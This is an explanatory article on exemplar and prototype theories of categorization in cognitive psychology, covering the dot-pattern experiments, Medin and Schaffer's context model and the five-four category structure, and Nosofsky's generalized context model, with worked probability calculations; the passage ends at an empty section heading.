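# Exemplar and prototype theories of categorization as precedents for generalizing from memorized examples

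## Categories, prototypes, exemplars and the meaning of generalization

Categorization is treating different things as the same kind of thing. Someone who categorizes an unfamiliar animal as a dog can expect it to bark, have an owner and eat dog food before seeing any evidence of this. A category is any set of things that people treat this way, such as birds or verbs of motion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have disagreed about what people must remember in order to categorize. Prototype theories hold that people remember a single summary of each category, the prototype, which is usually the average of its members, and compare new things with it. Exemplar theories hold that people remember the individual members they have met, the exemplars, and compare new things with those.

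The disagreement raises the question of whether any learner that answers new cases by consulting stored old ones has generalized or only recalled. People now ask this about neural networks, which learn from very large sets of examples and can sometimes reproduce them. Psychologists had already spent decades studying the same question in humans, using materials simple enough that the experimenter knew exactly what the learner had seen.

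### Categories without definitions

The older assumption was that a category has a definition. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, describe this "classical view" as the claim that all members of a category share properties that are necessary and sufficient for membership. Knowing the category then means knowing a rule, which is a condition on a few features that decides the response regardless of the other features. The experiments of the time suited this assumption because the experimenters had built a rule into the task. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956) showed people cards that differed in shape, color, quantity and border, and had them work out a hidden rule by picking cards to test. Later work in the same style found that "white and square" is easier to learn than "white if and only if square".

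Most everyday categories lack a definition that fits all their members and nothing else. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out in 1953 that no definition of "game" includes professional baseball and roulette but excludes wars and debates. Even "bachelor", which appears to mean simply an unmarried man, seems a poor description of the Pope. People are also unsure where categories end. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked the same people the same questions about category membership at different times and got surprisingly inconsistent answers.

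The psychologist Eleanor Rosch supplied much of the evidence that turned the field away from definitions. In her studies, people reliably rated some members of a category as more typical than others, such as a robin above an eagle as a bird, or a chair above a hammock as furniture. If a definition settled membership, everything that met it should be an equally good member. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) looked for the source of these ratings by asking people to list the properties of various members of a category, then counting how many of each member's properties the other members shared. The more properties a member shared with the others, the more typical people judged it to be. They called this structure family resemblance, after Wittgenstein. The members need not all have any one feature in common, but each shares several with many of the others.

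Typicality also predicts behavior in tasks where people aren't asked about it. Goldstone and colleagues report that people are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, name typical members sooner and more often when asked for examples, and are more willing to extend a newly learned property from a typical member to the rest of the category. People's use of "triangle" is graded too, even though the word has a definition, so these effects don't prove that categories lack definitions. Rosch's findings do show that when a category has a definition, people must consult something besides that definition.

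### The prototype as a stored summary

Murphy (2002), in the chapter *Theories*, notes that most researchers came to understand Rosch's prototype as a description of the whole category, in the form of a list of weighted features. Many readers took Rosch to mean that the mind keeps one ideal dog for all dogs, but Murphy notes that she explicitly denied this. For dogs, "short hair" might have a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one. A new animal gains the weight of every feature it shares with the list and loses some for every mismatch. If the total passes some threshold, the animal counts as a dog, so no single feature is required. Borderline cases are those near the threshold, and typical members reach it fastest, so the account explains the findings that were problems for the classical view.

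When items differ by degree, an average is a more natural summary than the most common value. If four lizards have tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the most common length is 3 inches and the average is 4. Reed (1972) formalized this version as a model that averages the members of each category on every dimension, then assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average.

### Posner and Keele's dot patterns

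Four years before Reed's model, Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) ran the experiment that did most to suggest that people store an average of the examples they see. They made their categories out of dots so that nobody could have seen them before. They placed nine dots at random on an invisible 30-by-30 grid and treated the result as a prototype, then made each member of the category by shifting every dot a small random amount. Robbins, Barresi and colleagues (1978) used the same method in *The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge* and give the probabilities for one level of distortion. A dot stayed put with probability 0.2, moved to one of the eight neighboring cells with probability 0.3, moved to the ring of sixteen cells beyond those with probability 0.4, and went farther with probability 0.1. On average a dot moved 1.91 cells, enough to make two members of a category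 look like different patterns.

During training, people saw only distortions of the prototypes, guessed the category of each, and were told whether they were right. The test added patterns they had never seen, including the prototypes themselves. People classified the unseen prototypes more accurately than new distortions, and they classified distortions more accurately the closer these were to the prototype. They also did well on the old training patterns, which people generally classify best in experiments of this kind. *Coding Systems in Perception and Cognition* (Posner, 1968), a progress report to the project's funder, describes an even odder effect found by some of Posner's co-workers. A researcher named Frost showed people a series of dot patterns and asked whether each had appeared before. After seeing several distortions of a prototype, people were as likely to call the prototype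 "old" as they were to recognize a pattern they had actually seen.

Psychologists read this as evidence that the mind stores an average. A trace is the record that one experience leaves in memory, and nobody in the experiment could have had a trace of the prototype. Yet people treated it as one of the best examples of its category, and even as familiar. The obvious explanation was that they had built the average during training and were comparing new patterns with it. Posner and Keele also tried to rule out the main rival explanation, that people were comparing each test pattern with the training patterns they remembered. They included some new distortions that were, on average, as far from the training patterns as the prototype was. If resemblance to remembered patterns were all that mattered, people should have found the prototype and these distortions equally easy to classify, but they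 found the prototype easier.

Their own conclusion was more guarded than the one later readers drew from it. They write in the abstract that people abstract information about the prototype from the stored instances very efficiently, but that it is unclear when they do so. It might happen while they learn the original patterns, or only when the prototype first appears in the test. Abstraction here means information about a category as a whole that is not tied to any one member, and the word covers both possibilities. If the second is right, memory need not contain an average until someone needs one to answer a question.

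### Doing without the average

Exemplar theories start from that second possibility. As Murphy describes the view, a person's concept of dogs is the set of dogs that the person remembers. When a new animal reminds the person of similar animals, the person gives it the same name. Responding to a new item based on its similarity to stored items is called analogy, and the formula that turns the differences between two items into a number for how alike they are is called a similarity function.

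In the dot experiments, the training patterns of a category scatter around the prototype, so the prototype is fairly close to all of them. A new distortion lies off to one side, near some training patterns and far from others. On this account, the prototype therefore tends to have the highest total similarity to everything in memory, even though the learner never computed or stored it.

Posner and Keele's control for distance was meant to block this argument, but Robbins and colleagues found a weakness in how they measured distance. Posner and Keele had used the city-block method, which adds a dot's horizontal shift to its vertical shift, while other work suggested that people judge resemblance by straight-line distance. Two patterns that are equally distant by one measure can differ by the other. A dot that moves three cells across and four up has moved seven cells by the city-block measure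 but five in a straight line, while a dot that moves seven cells straight up has moved seven by both. Measured in straight lines, the prototype was closer to the training patterns than the control distortions were, so an exemplar account would predict its advantage. In the same year, Medin and Schaffer published the first full exemplar model, and Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, later simulated the main dot-pattern results with a program that stores no prototype.

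The two accounts differ in principle about items very near the center of a category. *Categorization*, an article on animal cognition, explains the difference with an imaginary vervet monkey that has to recognize eagles. If the monkey stores every eagle it has seen, no new bird can be close to all of them at once, so there is a limit to how eagle-like a bird can seem. If it stores their average, a new bird can match that average almost perfectly, and the monkey's confidence can keep rising as the match improves. Under both accounts the prototype should be classified best, so the fact that people classify it well is weak evidence for choosing between them.

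Robbins and colleagues tried a different way to distinguish the accounts. They trained students on four distortions of each of two prototypes until the students had gone through all eight patterns twice without a mistake. Then they reversed the correct answer for half of the patterns. A student who remembers only a summary of each category cannot tell which patterns have changed, and should make as many errors on the unchanged patterns as on the changed ones. A student who remembers each pattern with its answer should make errors mainly on the changed ones. When the reversal came straight after training, changed patterns accounted for 67 percent of the errors. The figure was 71 percent for students who had learned unrelated patterns, which they could only remember separately because there was no category to summarize. It fell to 57 percent when the experimenters reversed the answers for new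 distortions. So the students had been relying on their memories of particular patterns.

After a delay of one or three days, this difference disappeared: the students made errors equally often on changed and unchanged patterns, though they could still classify accurately before the reversal. Robbins and colleagues concluded that some abstract knowledge of the category had outlasted the memory of its members. That reading is reasonable but not the only one. Hintzman's program also reproduces a faster loss of old patterns than of prototypes, and it stores only fading traces of individual patterns.

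### Memorization, recall, generalization and extrapolation

The dot-pattern experiments show why memorization and generalization, which everyday speech treats as opposites, need careful definitions. Memorization is keeping information about particular training items beyond what the general pattern implies. Recall is giving a stored response to an item seen before, and generalization is responding correctly to new items. A student who correctly labels a training pattern on seeing it again may simply be recalling the label, but one who correctly labels the unseen prototype has generalized, whatever form the underlying memory takes. The same learner can both memorize and generalize, because memorization concerns what the learner stores and generalization concerns what the learner can do.

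In a more recent experiment, reported in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 people were trained to remember particular pairs of animals and habitats. They later gave the right habitat for 68 percent of the animals they had studied and 60 percent of animals they had never seen, where guessing would give 50. Their accuracy on unseen prototypes was roughly 12 percentage points higher than on the studied animals. The effects are modest, but they follow the pattern familiar from category training, although the training was aimed at memory.

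Extrapolation is a more demanding kind of generalization, to items outside the range or feature combinations seen in training. Classifying an unseen prototype correctly is not extrapolation, because the prototype lies in the middle of the training patterns. Posner and Keele came closer to testing extrapolation when they varied how much the training patterns differed from one another. People who had learned more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. An average does not record spread, so these people must have learned more than the average. However, some of the gain may have come from looser standards. In follow-up work that Posner reports, people trained on highly variable categories accepted more new patterns as members, both correctly and incorrectly.

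A neural network has no list of stored cases, only weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit drives the next, but weights can still hold information about particular items. *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage* (Knapp and Anderson, 1983) shows this with a very simple network that learns to give the same response, g, to every training item. The items are f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, each a string of numbers. Learning an item adds a small amount to every weight, so no weight belongs to any one item. When a new item x arrives, the network produces g with a strength of f₁·x + f₂·x + … + fₙ·x, where each product measures how similar x is to one training item, so every training item still affects the answer. If each item is written as the category's central pattern p plus its own deviation, d₁, d₂ and so on, the strength becomes n(p·x) + (d₁ + … + dₙ)·x. After many varied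 items the deviations largely cancel, and the network behaves as if it had learned p repeatedly. After only a few items they do not cancel, and the remainder pulls the answers toward the particular training items, which is memorization in the sense defined above. Present-day networks have many layers and do not simply add up their training items, so the algebra does not carry over exactly, but their weights can also mix general patterns with information about particular items.

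Knapp and Anderson found the same shift in people who learned dot patterns. After training on a few examples per category, people's accuracy on new patterns depended on similarity to those examples, and after training on many it depended on similarity to the prototype. The sum f₁·x + … + fₙ·x is n times the similarity of x to the average of the training items, so in this network comparing x with every example is the same calculation as comparing it with their average. Behavior that follows this formula therefore can't show whether memory holds the examples or only their average. Exemplar and prototype accounts can make different predictions only if similarity follows some other formula.

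## Medin and Schaffer's experiment: classifying new items from stored ones

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed an exemplar model in which similarity is a product over features, rather than a sum as in Knapp and Anderson's network. Because of this change, the exemplar and prototype accounts make different predictions about which items people should find easy, and Medin and Schaffer designed a set of nine items to test them. Psychologists used the same set for the next twenty years, and the case for exemplar theory came to depend largely on results from it.

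### The context model

Medin and Schaffer's context model applies to items whose features each have two possible values, such as red or blue. Writing 1 for one value and 0 for the other gives each item a short code. If the features are color, form, size and number, in that order, 1001 might stand for one small red circle and 0110 for two large blue triangles.

The model stores each training item together with its category. To classify a new item, it first compares that item with every stored one. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number s between 0 and 1, so two differences give s² and three give s³. The model then adds up the similarities to the stored members of each category and divides:

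P(A) = total similarity to stored A items ÷ total similarity to all stored items

In the full model, each feature has its own s, which gets smaller when a person attends to that feature. The examples below use the same s for every feature.

Medin and Schaffer suggest that a new item may bring one stored item to mind, with similar items more likely to come up than dissimilar ones, and that the person then answers with that item's category. If so, the formula gives the chance that the remembered item belongs to category A, and people need not compute the sum in their heads.

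Because the context model multiplies similarities across features, one close match counts for more than several moderate ones. If a new item differs from one stored item in one feature and from another in three, its total similarity to them is s + s³. If it differs from each in two features, the total is 2s². The first total is larger for any s between 0 and 1, because s + s³ − 2s² equals s(1 − s)², which is positive. A model that adds up matching features would treat the two cases alike, since both have four differences in total. Multiplication also lets a single difference rule an item out. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but isn't mistaken for one.

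### The five-four structure

The nine training items form what psychologists call the five-four structure. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. On each feature, most A items have a 1, so the prototype of A is 1111, which is not among the training items. The prototype of B is 0000, although its members split evenly on the second feature. No single feature determines an item's category, but a prototype learner could still sort all nine correctly by ignoring the second feature and going by the majority of the other three.

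The key items are 1110 and 1010, which differ only on the second feature, where only 1110 matches the prototype, 1111. Whatever weights a prototype model gives the features, 1110 is at least as close to the prototype as 1010 is, so it should be at least as easy.

The context model predicts that 1010 is easier to classify than 1110. With s = 0.2, item 1010 matches itself (1), differs in one feature from 1110 and 1011 (0.2 each), and differs in three from 1101 and 0111 (0.008 each), for a category A total of 1.416. In category B, it differs in two features from 1100, 0110 and 0000 (0.04 each) and in three from 0001 (0.008), for a total of 0.128. P(A) is therefore 1.416 ÷ 1.544, or 0.92. Item 1110 has a similar total for category A, 1.32, but it differs in only one feature from two B items, 1100 and 0110. These raise its B total to 0.41 and lower its P(A) to 0.76.

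The unseen item 1111, the prototype of A, differs in one feature from four of the A items and in two from the fifth, and it is not close to any item in B. Its P(A) is 0.84 ÷ 0.93, or 0.90. The model therefore classifies the prototype as an excellent member of A without having stored or computed it.

The table lists these predictions for the nine training items alongside the average number of errors people made on each while learning. One group learned geometric shapes and another learned simple drawn faces.

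| Item | Category | Features shared with own prototype | Context model, probability correct (s = 0.2) | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | A | 3 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0000 | B | 4 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 1010 | A | 2 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 0001 | B | 3 | 0.90 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 1101 | A | 3 | 0.82 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 | A | 3 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
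| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 12.9 |

For the shapes, the errors follow the order the model predicts almost exactly, even with the same s for every feature. The predictions fit the faces less closely, partly because some facial features stood out more than others.

### What the participants did

Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with 32 adults in each. Participants guessed the category of each item, learned whether they were right, and repeated the set until they stopped making errors or reached a limit. They then took a test without feedback that mixed old and new items.

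The first experiment used a smaller set, with 1111, 1010 and 0101 in category A and 0000, 1011 and 0100 in category B. The new items came in mirror-image pairs such as 0111 and 1000. A model that adds up evidence from separate features must treat both members of a pair alike, so people should place 0111 in A as readily as 1000 in B. The context model predicts that 0111 will be easier to classify, because it is one feature away from two A items and no B item, while 1000 is one feature away from one item in each category. People's ratings matched the context model's prediction for all three pairs, both shortly after training and a week later, and again in a final test with the training cards laid out in view. The final test did not require memory, so the result probably comes from how people judge similarity rather than from gaps in memory. A defender of prototypes could object that these were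 not proper categories, because 1011 belonged to B although most of its features were more common in A.

Medin and Schaffer addressed that objection with the five-four structure, which they used in the second and third experiments. With shapes, people made reliably more errors on 1110 than on 1010 while learning. With faces, the difference was too small to be reliable across the whole group, but it was reliable among the 14 people who mastered the set, and all 14 later classified 1010 faster than 1110.

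The final choices give less clear evidence. In the test after training with shapes, people put 1010 in category A 88 percent of the time and 1110 78 percent of the time, but their ratings of the two items did not differ reliably. With faces, both figures were 97 percent. The advantage of 1010 therefore rests on errors during learning and on response speed. For the shapes, Medin and Schaffer also correlated each model's ranking of the items with the actual ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. The context model reached 0.99 for learning errors, compared with 0.81 for the best additive model, but the two were nearly level for final choices, at 0.81 and 0.79.

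People put the unseen 1111 in category A 94 percent of the time with shapes and 98 percent with faces, more often than they did any A item they had studied. In the experiment with shapes, no participant recognized it as new. This replicates Frost's finding with dots, using simple features instead. The context model predicts the result because 1111 has more close neighbors in memory than any other new item. The fourth experiment tested that explanation with a different set of eleven training items. People correctly identified a new item as new 38 percent of the time when it closely resembled two training items, 28 percent when it resembled three, and 24 percent when it resembled four.

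The model can also explain why people forget old items faster than prototypes. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctness, which raises s. In the five-four structure, raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers P(A) from 0.92 to 0.72 for the studied item 1010, but only from 0.90 to 0.77 for the unseen prototype 1111. The prototype ends up with the higher probability even though the model stores only studied items. A similar change could explain the effect of delay that Robbins and colleagues found.

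### The case that people were only memorizing

Only 19 of 32 participants learned the nine items within 16 rounds when the items were shapes, and only 14 of 32 learned them within 32 rounds when they were faces. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that sets like this lead people to memorize, because the items are few and often repeated and the categories barely differ. They measured the difference by dividing the average similarity within categories by the average similarity between them. The ratio was about 1.3 in typical experiments, where 1 would mean no difference.

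For their own experiments, they built a set of six-letter nonsense words with a ratio of about 1.8, using pairs of prototypes such as *gafuzi* and *wysero*. In one version, each category had seven words: the prototype, five words that differed from it in one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the prototype of the other category. Sixteen people each classified words over 560 trials. For more than 200 trials, the participants got better at classifying the prototypes but put the exceptions in the wrong category, even though they had seen each exception about 16 times and a buzzer sounded after every mistake.

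Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. The prototype model had the smaller error over the first three blocks (0.47 against 0.56), and the exemplar model had the smaller error over the last three (0.30 against 0.65). In an earlier experiment with similar words, the early gap in favor of the prototype model averaged 0.065. Simulated learners that used only prototypes produced a gap of 0.07, so people's early answers looked as prototype-based as they could on this measure. When each category had only four items, however, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage. Drawings of insects gave the same results as words.

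Early in learning, people's answers showed a very sharp difference between typical items and exceptions. Comparing an item with all the stored ones predicts a smaller difference, partly because stored items have unusual features of their own. Smith and Minda give a rough count for the item 010000, from a category of seven whose prototype is 000000. Across all the stored items, it shares 29 features with members of its own category and 13 with members of the other, so 69 percent of the evidence favors the right answer. When it is compared with only the two prototypes, it shares five features with the right one and one with the wrong one, so 83 percent of the evidence favors the right answer.

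Smith and Minda concluded that people begin with prototypes and gradually memorize individual items. This memorizing is simpler than the kind the context model assumes, because a stored item helps only when the same item appears again. People generalize to new items from the prototypes, whereas in the context model they use stored items for both recall and generalization.

Two years later, Smith and Minda (2000), in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, reanalyzed 30 sets of results from the five-four structure. They found that exemplar models fitted the results better only because those models reproduce people's higher accuracy on training items. Other models did equally well once they had a way to favor those items. The advantage of 1010 over 1110, which exemplar theory predicts, did not hold overall. Robert Nosofsky, who had developed the context model further, replied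 that many of the data sets came from experiments whose changes to the task made them poor tests of either theory. He also found it implausible that a stored item would help people classify an exact match but not help at all with a near one.

Someone who had only memorized nine separate answers would have no answer for the unseen prototype, 1111, yet people classified it very well. So people were generalizing, but as with the dot patterns, a high score for the prototype doesn't show how they did it.

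### The response-scaling exponent

The exemplar side's reply to the 1998 experiments turned on the step between memory and answer. In the context model, a person whose stored items favor category A by 60 to 40 answers A 60 percent of the time. But the same person might reasonably answer A every time. Later exemplar models allow for this by raising both totals to a power, γ:

P(A) = S_Aᵞ ÷ (S_Aᵞ + S_Bᵞ)

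S_A and S_B are the new item's total similarities to the stored members of each category. Setting γ = 1 gives the original context model. A larger γ moves the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without changing what is stored in memory. With γ = 3, for example, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.98.

Smith and Minda had already considered this version and distrusted it. When they fitted it to people's early answers, the exponent was about 3.4, and s would be roughly 0.72 if people attended equally to all six letters. These values are close to those at which the exemplar model most closely resembles a prototype model. Knapp and Anderson's network helps explain why. The closer s is to 1, the more a product of similarities behaves like the sum in that network, where the examples and their average give the same answers. The exponent then restores the sharp difference between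 typical items and exceptions. Smith and Minda asked why anyone would describe such behavior as exemplar use when "prototype" describes it more simply.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how they choose. An exemplar model with the exponent accounted for all of Smith and Minda's results, including the early ones. This is weak evidence by itself, since an extra adjustable number will improve most fits. Their stronger argument was that Smith and Minda had fitted their models only to items that people were learning, including the prototypes, and had not checked whether a prototype model predicts how people classify new items. In experiments that included new items, the exemplar model predicted people's choices better than the prototype models did.

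### A brain-imaging test

Two models can predict the same answers through different processes. In the example with s = 0.2, the context model gives nearly the same probability to 1010 and 1111. Yet 1010 has a total similarity of 1.54 to everything in memory and 1111 only 0.93, because 1010 was a training item and matches its own stored copy. In a prototype model, by contrast, 1111 is a perfect match and 1010 a poor one. If brain activity varies with the strength of the match, measuring it could distinguish models that predict the same answers.

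Mack, Preston and Love (2013) ran such a test with the five-four structure in *Decoding the brain's algorithm for categorization from its neural implementation*. According to UT Austin's *New Study Decodes Brain’s Process for Decision Making*, 20 people sorted shapes into two categories while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The two models fitted their choices about equally well, but the brain activity was significantly more consistent with the internal quantities of the exemplar model. Bowman and colleagues (2020), summarizing these results in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, report that parts of the lateral occipital, prefrontal and parietal cortex followed the exemplar model's predictions and that no region followed the prototype model's.

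This is good evidence about how people handle the five-four structure, but Smith and Minda's objection applies here too. If the structure makes people memorize items, their brains should show signs of individual memories. Bowman and colleagues scanned people as they learned items with eight features. Activity in one set of brain regions matched the exemplar model and activity in another matched the prototype model, so the kind of memory a scan detects may depend on the task.

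### Two ways to estimate a probability

Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese proposed in 1995 that prototype and exemplar models are two solutions to one statistical problem. A learner who knew how often each category produces each possible item could classify as accurately as possible by choosing the category more likely to have produced the item. But learners have to estimate these frequencies from examples. When features vary continuously, statisticians call this probability density estimation.

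A prototype learner assumes that the distribution has a simple form and estimates a few numbers to describe it. In the five-four structure, such a learner might record only how often each feature has the value 1. The proportions are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 in category A, and 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in category B. If the learner treats the features as independent, it gives 1110 a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.154, in category A and 0.023 in category B. Five of the nine training items belong to A, so P(A) for 1110 is 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.85 for 1010. The learner therefore ranks 1110 above 1010, the reverse of the context model's order.

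An exemplar learner assumes no particular form. It spreads probability around each stored item, giving less to items that differ more from it, and averages over the category. If each difference reduces the probability by the factor s, the estimate for category A is S_A ÷ [5(1 + s)⁴], where dividing by (1 + s)⁴ makes the probabilities of all sixteen possible items add up to 1. Multiplying by the proportion of training items in A, 5/9, cancels the 5. The calculation for B cancels its 4 in the same way, so P(A) is S_A ÷ (S_A + S_B), which is the context model's formula.

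The prototype method assumes that a category has a simple form, so it needs few examples, but if the assumption is wrong, more examples will not correct the error. The exemplar method needs more examples but can eventually capture a category of any shape, including its exceptions. A sensible learner might therefore start with something like a prototype and come to rely on exemplars later. Smith and Minda saw something similar, although their participants kept seeing the same fourteen words, so additional trials improved their memory of those words without giving them new evidence about the category.

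### Clusters and the path between the two

Many possibilities lie between storing one average per category and storing a separate record of every item, because a learner could divide the members of a category into groups and store an average of each group. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, applied a model of this kind to the data that Smith and Minda had reanalyzed. Five items can be divided into groups in 52 ways and four items in 15, so the five-four structure allows 780 combinations, including the prototype and exemplar models.

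Cluster models form the groups as they learn. In John Anderson's 1991 rational model, each new item either joins an existing cluster or starts another, depending partly on how well it fits each cluster and partly on the cluster's size. After n items, the probability that the next item joins a cluster with m members, before its features are considered, is cm ÷ (1 − c + cn). The probability that it starts a new cluster is (1 − c) ÷ (1 − c + cn). The number c, between 0 and 1, controls how readily items group together. At c = 0 every item gets its own cluster, as in an exemplar model, and at c = 1 all items share one. If c = 0.5 and the first three items are in a single cluster, the fourth has a 75 percent chance of joining them before its features are considered.

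SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, starts with a single cluster. It gives each new item the answer that goes with the most similar cluster and adjusts that cluster toward the item. If the answer is wrong, it creates a new cluster at that item. A regular category may need only one cluster, which then works like a prototype, while an exception gets its own cluster, which works like an exemplar. On this account, learners store more detail when a category is more irregular.

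*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called Cobweb, which keeps both averages and individual items in a tree of concepts. The leaves correspond to individual items, and the nodes above them hold feature frequencies for larger and larger groups. As each training item arrives, Cobweb can add it to an existing concept, create a new concept, merge two concepts or split one. It picks the option that makes concepts most informative about features. To classify a new item, it finds the nodes that make the item's features most probable and combines their predictions, so both a broad summary and a single stored item can contribute to the answer.

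On the five-four structure, the program made nearly the same predictions as the context model and correctly ranked 1010 above 1110. On Smith and Minda's words, it misclassified the exceptions at first, barely improved over several blocks, and then began to get them right, much as people had. But when it began to get them right depended on a setting called α, which makes the program behave as if it had already seen every feature value α times in each concept. MacLellan and colleagues set α to 2 for the words and to 0.1 for Medin and Schaffer's items. With α below 0.6, the program got the exceptions right from the first block. The simulations show that one system can move from prototype-like to exemplar-like behavior, but they don't yet explain why people make the change when they do.

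### Verdicts on exemplar theory

Smith and Minda concluded that any full account must include prototypes, not only exemplars, especially for early learning and for large, well-separated categories. In 2016, Gregory Murphy argued more broadly that there is no exemplar theory of concepts in general, though he accepted that exemplars matter in laboratory category learning and in some everyday judgments. Nobody had worked out how remembered individuals could explain, for example, how people combine two concepts into a new one or arrange concepts in hierarchies. People also learn facts about whole categories by being told them, without meeting a single member.

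Medin and Schaffer had conceded much of this at the start. They accepted that people have knowledge about categories as wholes, and that others often teach it to them directly. They claimed that people don't use this knowledge when they classify items in tasks like these. Neither Murphy's criticism nor the results on small categories refute that narrower claim. For larger categories, exemplar theorists rely on the response-scaling exponent and on predictions for new items, and Nosofsky and his colleagues have since extended the test to natural categories such as rocks.

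Medin and Schaffer also argued, independently of model fit, that storing individual items preserves information a learner may need later. Size helps in telling dogs from cats but domesticity does not, so a learner who kept only a summary of what had been useful would discard domesticity. That learner would then lack the information needed to tell dogs from wolves.

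## The generalized context model: how learned attention changes what stored examples teach

A learner can use the same memories to tell dogs from cats and dogs from wolves by changing only how much each feature counts. In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky built this idea into the generalized context model, or GCM. It extends Medin and Schaffer's context model to features that vary by degree, and it gives each feature an attention weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts when the model computes similarity. Because the weights can change while the stored items stay the same, it is not obvious how much each contributes to the model's generalization.

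### The model, step by step

The GCM treats each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size or angle. Psychologists often locate the points by multidimensional scaling, a method that places items close together if people rate them as alike or confuse them. The model then classifies a new item x in four steps. It starts by measuring the distance from x to every stored item y:

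d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The attention weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The formula gives a weighted city-block distance, which suits dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. For dimensions that people tend to perceive as one, such as the brightness and saturation of a color, the model uses a weighted straight-line distance.

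Next, the model turns each distance into a similarity:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity shrinks toward 0 as distance grows. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast it shrinks. Nosofsky took the exponential form from Roger Shepard, who had found in many data sets that the tendency to treat one thing like another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

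The last two steps are the same as in the context model. The GCM adds up the similarities to the stored members of each category, giving S_A and S_B, and sets the probability of answering A to S_A ÷ (S_A + S_B). Later versions raise both sums to the power γ.

With city-block distance, the exponential makes similarity a product over dimensions, as in the context model. If features can only be 0 or 1, a mismatch on a dimension multiplies similarity by exp(−c · w), which is the context model's s for that feature. A larger weight makes s smaller, so a mismatch lowers similarity more. For example, Medin and Schaffer's mannequin seems very like a person if the context emphasizes appearance and very unlike one if it emphasizes being alive, as *The generalized context model* (2012), a book chapter, points out.

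### Two stored items and three sets of weights

Suppose memory holds one item from each category, A = (0,0) and B = (1,1), and c is 4. A new item, (0,1), matches A on the first dimension and B on the second, so its distance to A is w₂ and its distance to B is w₁. With equal weights, both distances are 0.5, both similarities are exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, and P(A) is 0.50.

If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the distance to A falls to 0.1 and similarity to A rises to exp(−0.4), or 0.67. The distance to B rises to 0.9 and similarity to B falls to exp(−3.6), or 0.027. P(A) is now 0.67 ÷ 0.697, or 0.96. The table gives P(A) for all four possible items.

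| Item | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), stored as A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (0,1), new | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (1,0), new | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| (1,1), stored as B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the middle column, the model behaves almost exactly as if it were following the rule "0 on the first dimension means A". In the last column, it seems to follow a rule about the second dimension. Its memory contains the same two items throughout, and no rule. Its answers to those items don't change either, so an experimenter who tested only the stored items could not tell which dimension the model was using.

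### From confusions to categories

Nosofsky's main test of the model, published in 1986, compared how people identified and categorized the same items. Two people worked with sixteen semicircles, which came in four sizes and contained a line at one of four angles. In the identification task, each semicircle had its own name. In the categorization tasks, the participants sorted the semicircles into two groups, which Nosofsky defined in four different ways.

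Identification errors show which items a person finds alike. In the model, a person who sees item j gives the name of item i with probability s(i, j) divided by the total similarity of j to all sixteen items. A full record of the confusions has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, but the model needs only two coordinates per item (32 numbers), plus c and the weights. It can then also use these values to predict categorization.

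The simplest prediction, which Nosofsky called the mapping hypothesis, is that people categorize an item by naming it to themselves and giving the category that goes with the name. They would then make errors only when they mistook an item for a member of another category. Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had tested this idea in 1961 and found that it predicted categorization poorly when people could attend to the dimensions separately. One possible reason was that people had formed an abstraction such as a prototype. Shepard and his colleagues suggested another, that people attended to different dimensions when categorizing items than when naming them.

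Suppose category A contains (0,0) and (0,1), and category B contains (1,0) and (1,1). Only the first dimension matters for categorizing the items, but a person needs both to name all four. With equal weights and c = 4, the model names (0,1) correctly 78 percent of the time and gives it the other A item's name 10 percent of the time, so the mapping hypothesis predicts the right category on 88 percent of trials. If the person puts all attention on the first dimension when categorizing, the predicted accuracy rises to 98 percent.

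The positions Nosofsky estimated from the confusions predicted how the two participants categorized the semicircles, provided that the weights could differ between tasks. He found some evidence that people distribute attention in the way that gets them the most correct answers. The participants also seemed to have added items to their categories by inference, without being told where those items belonged. Two people are too few to show much about how learners vary, but each supplied enough data for a detailed fit.

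### How ALCOVE learns the weights

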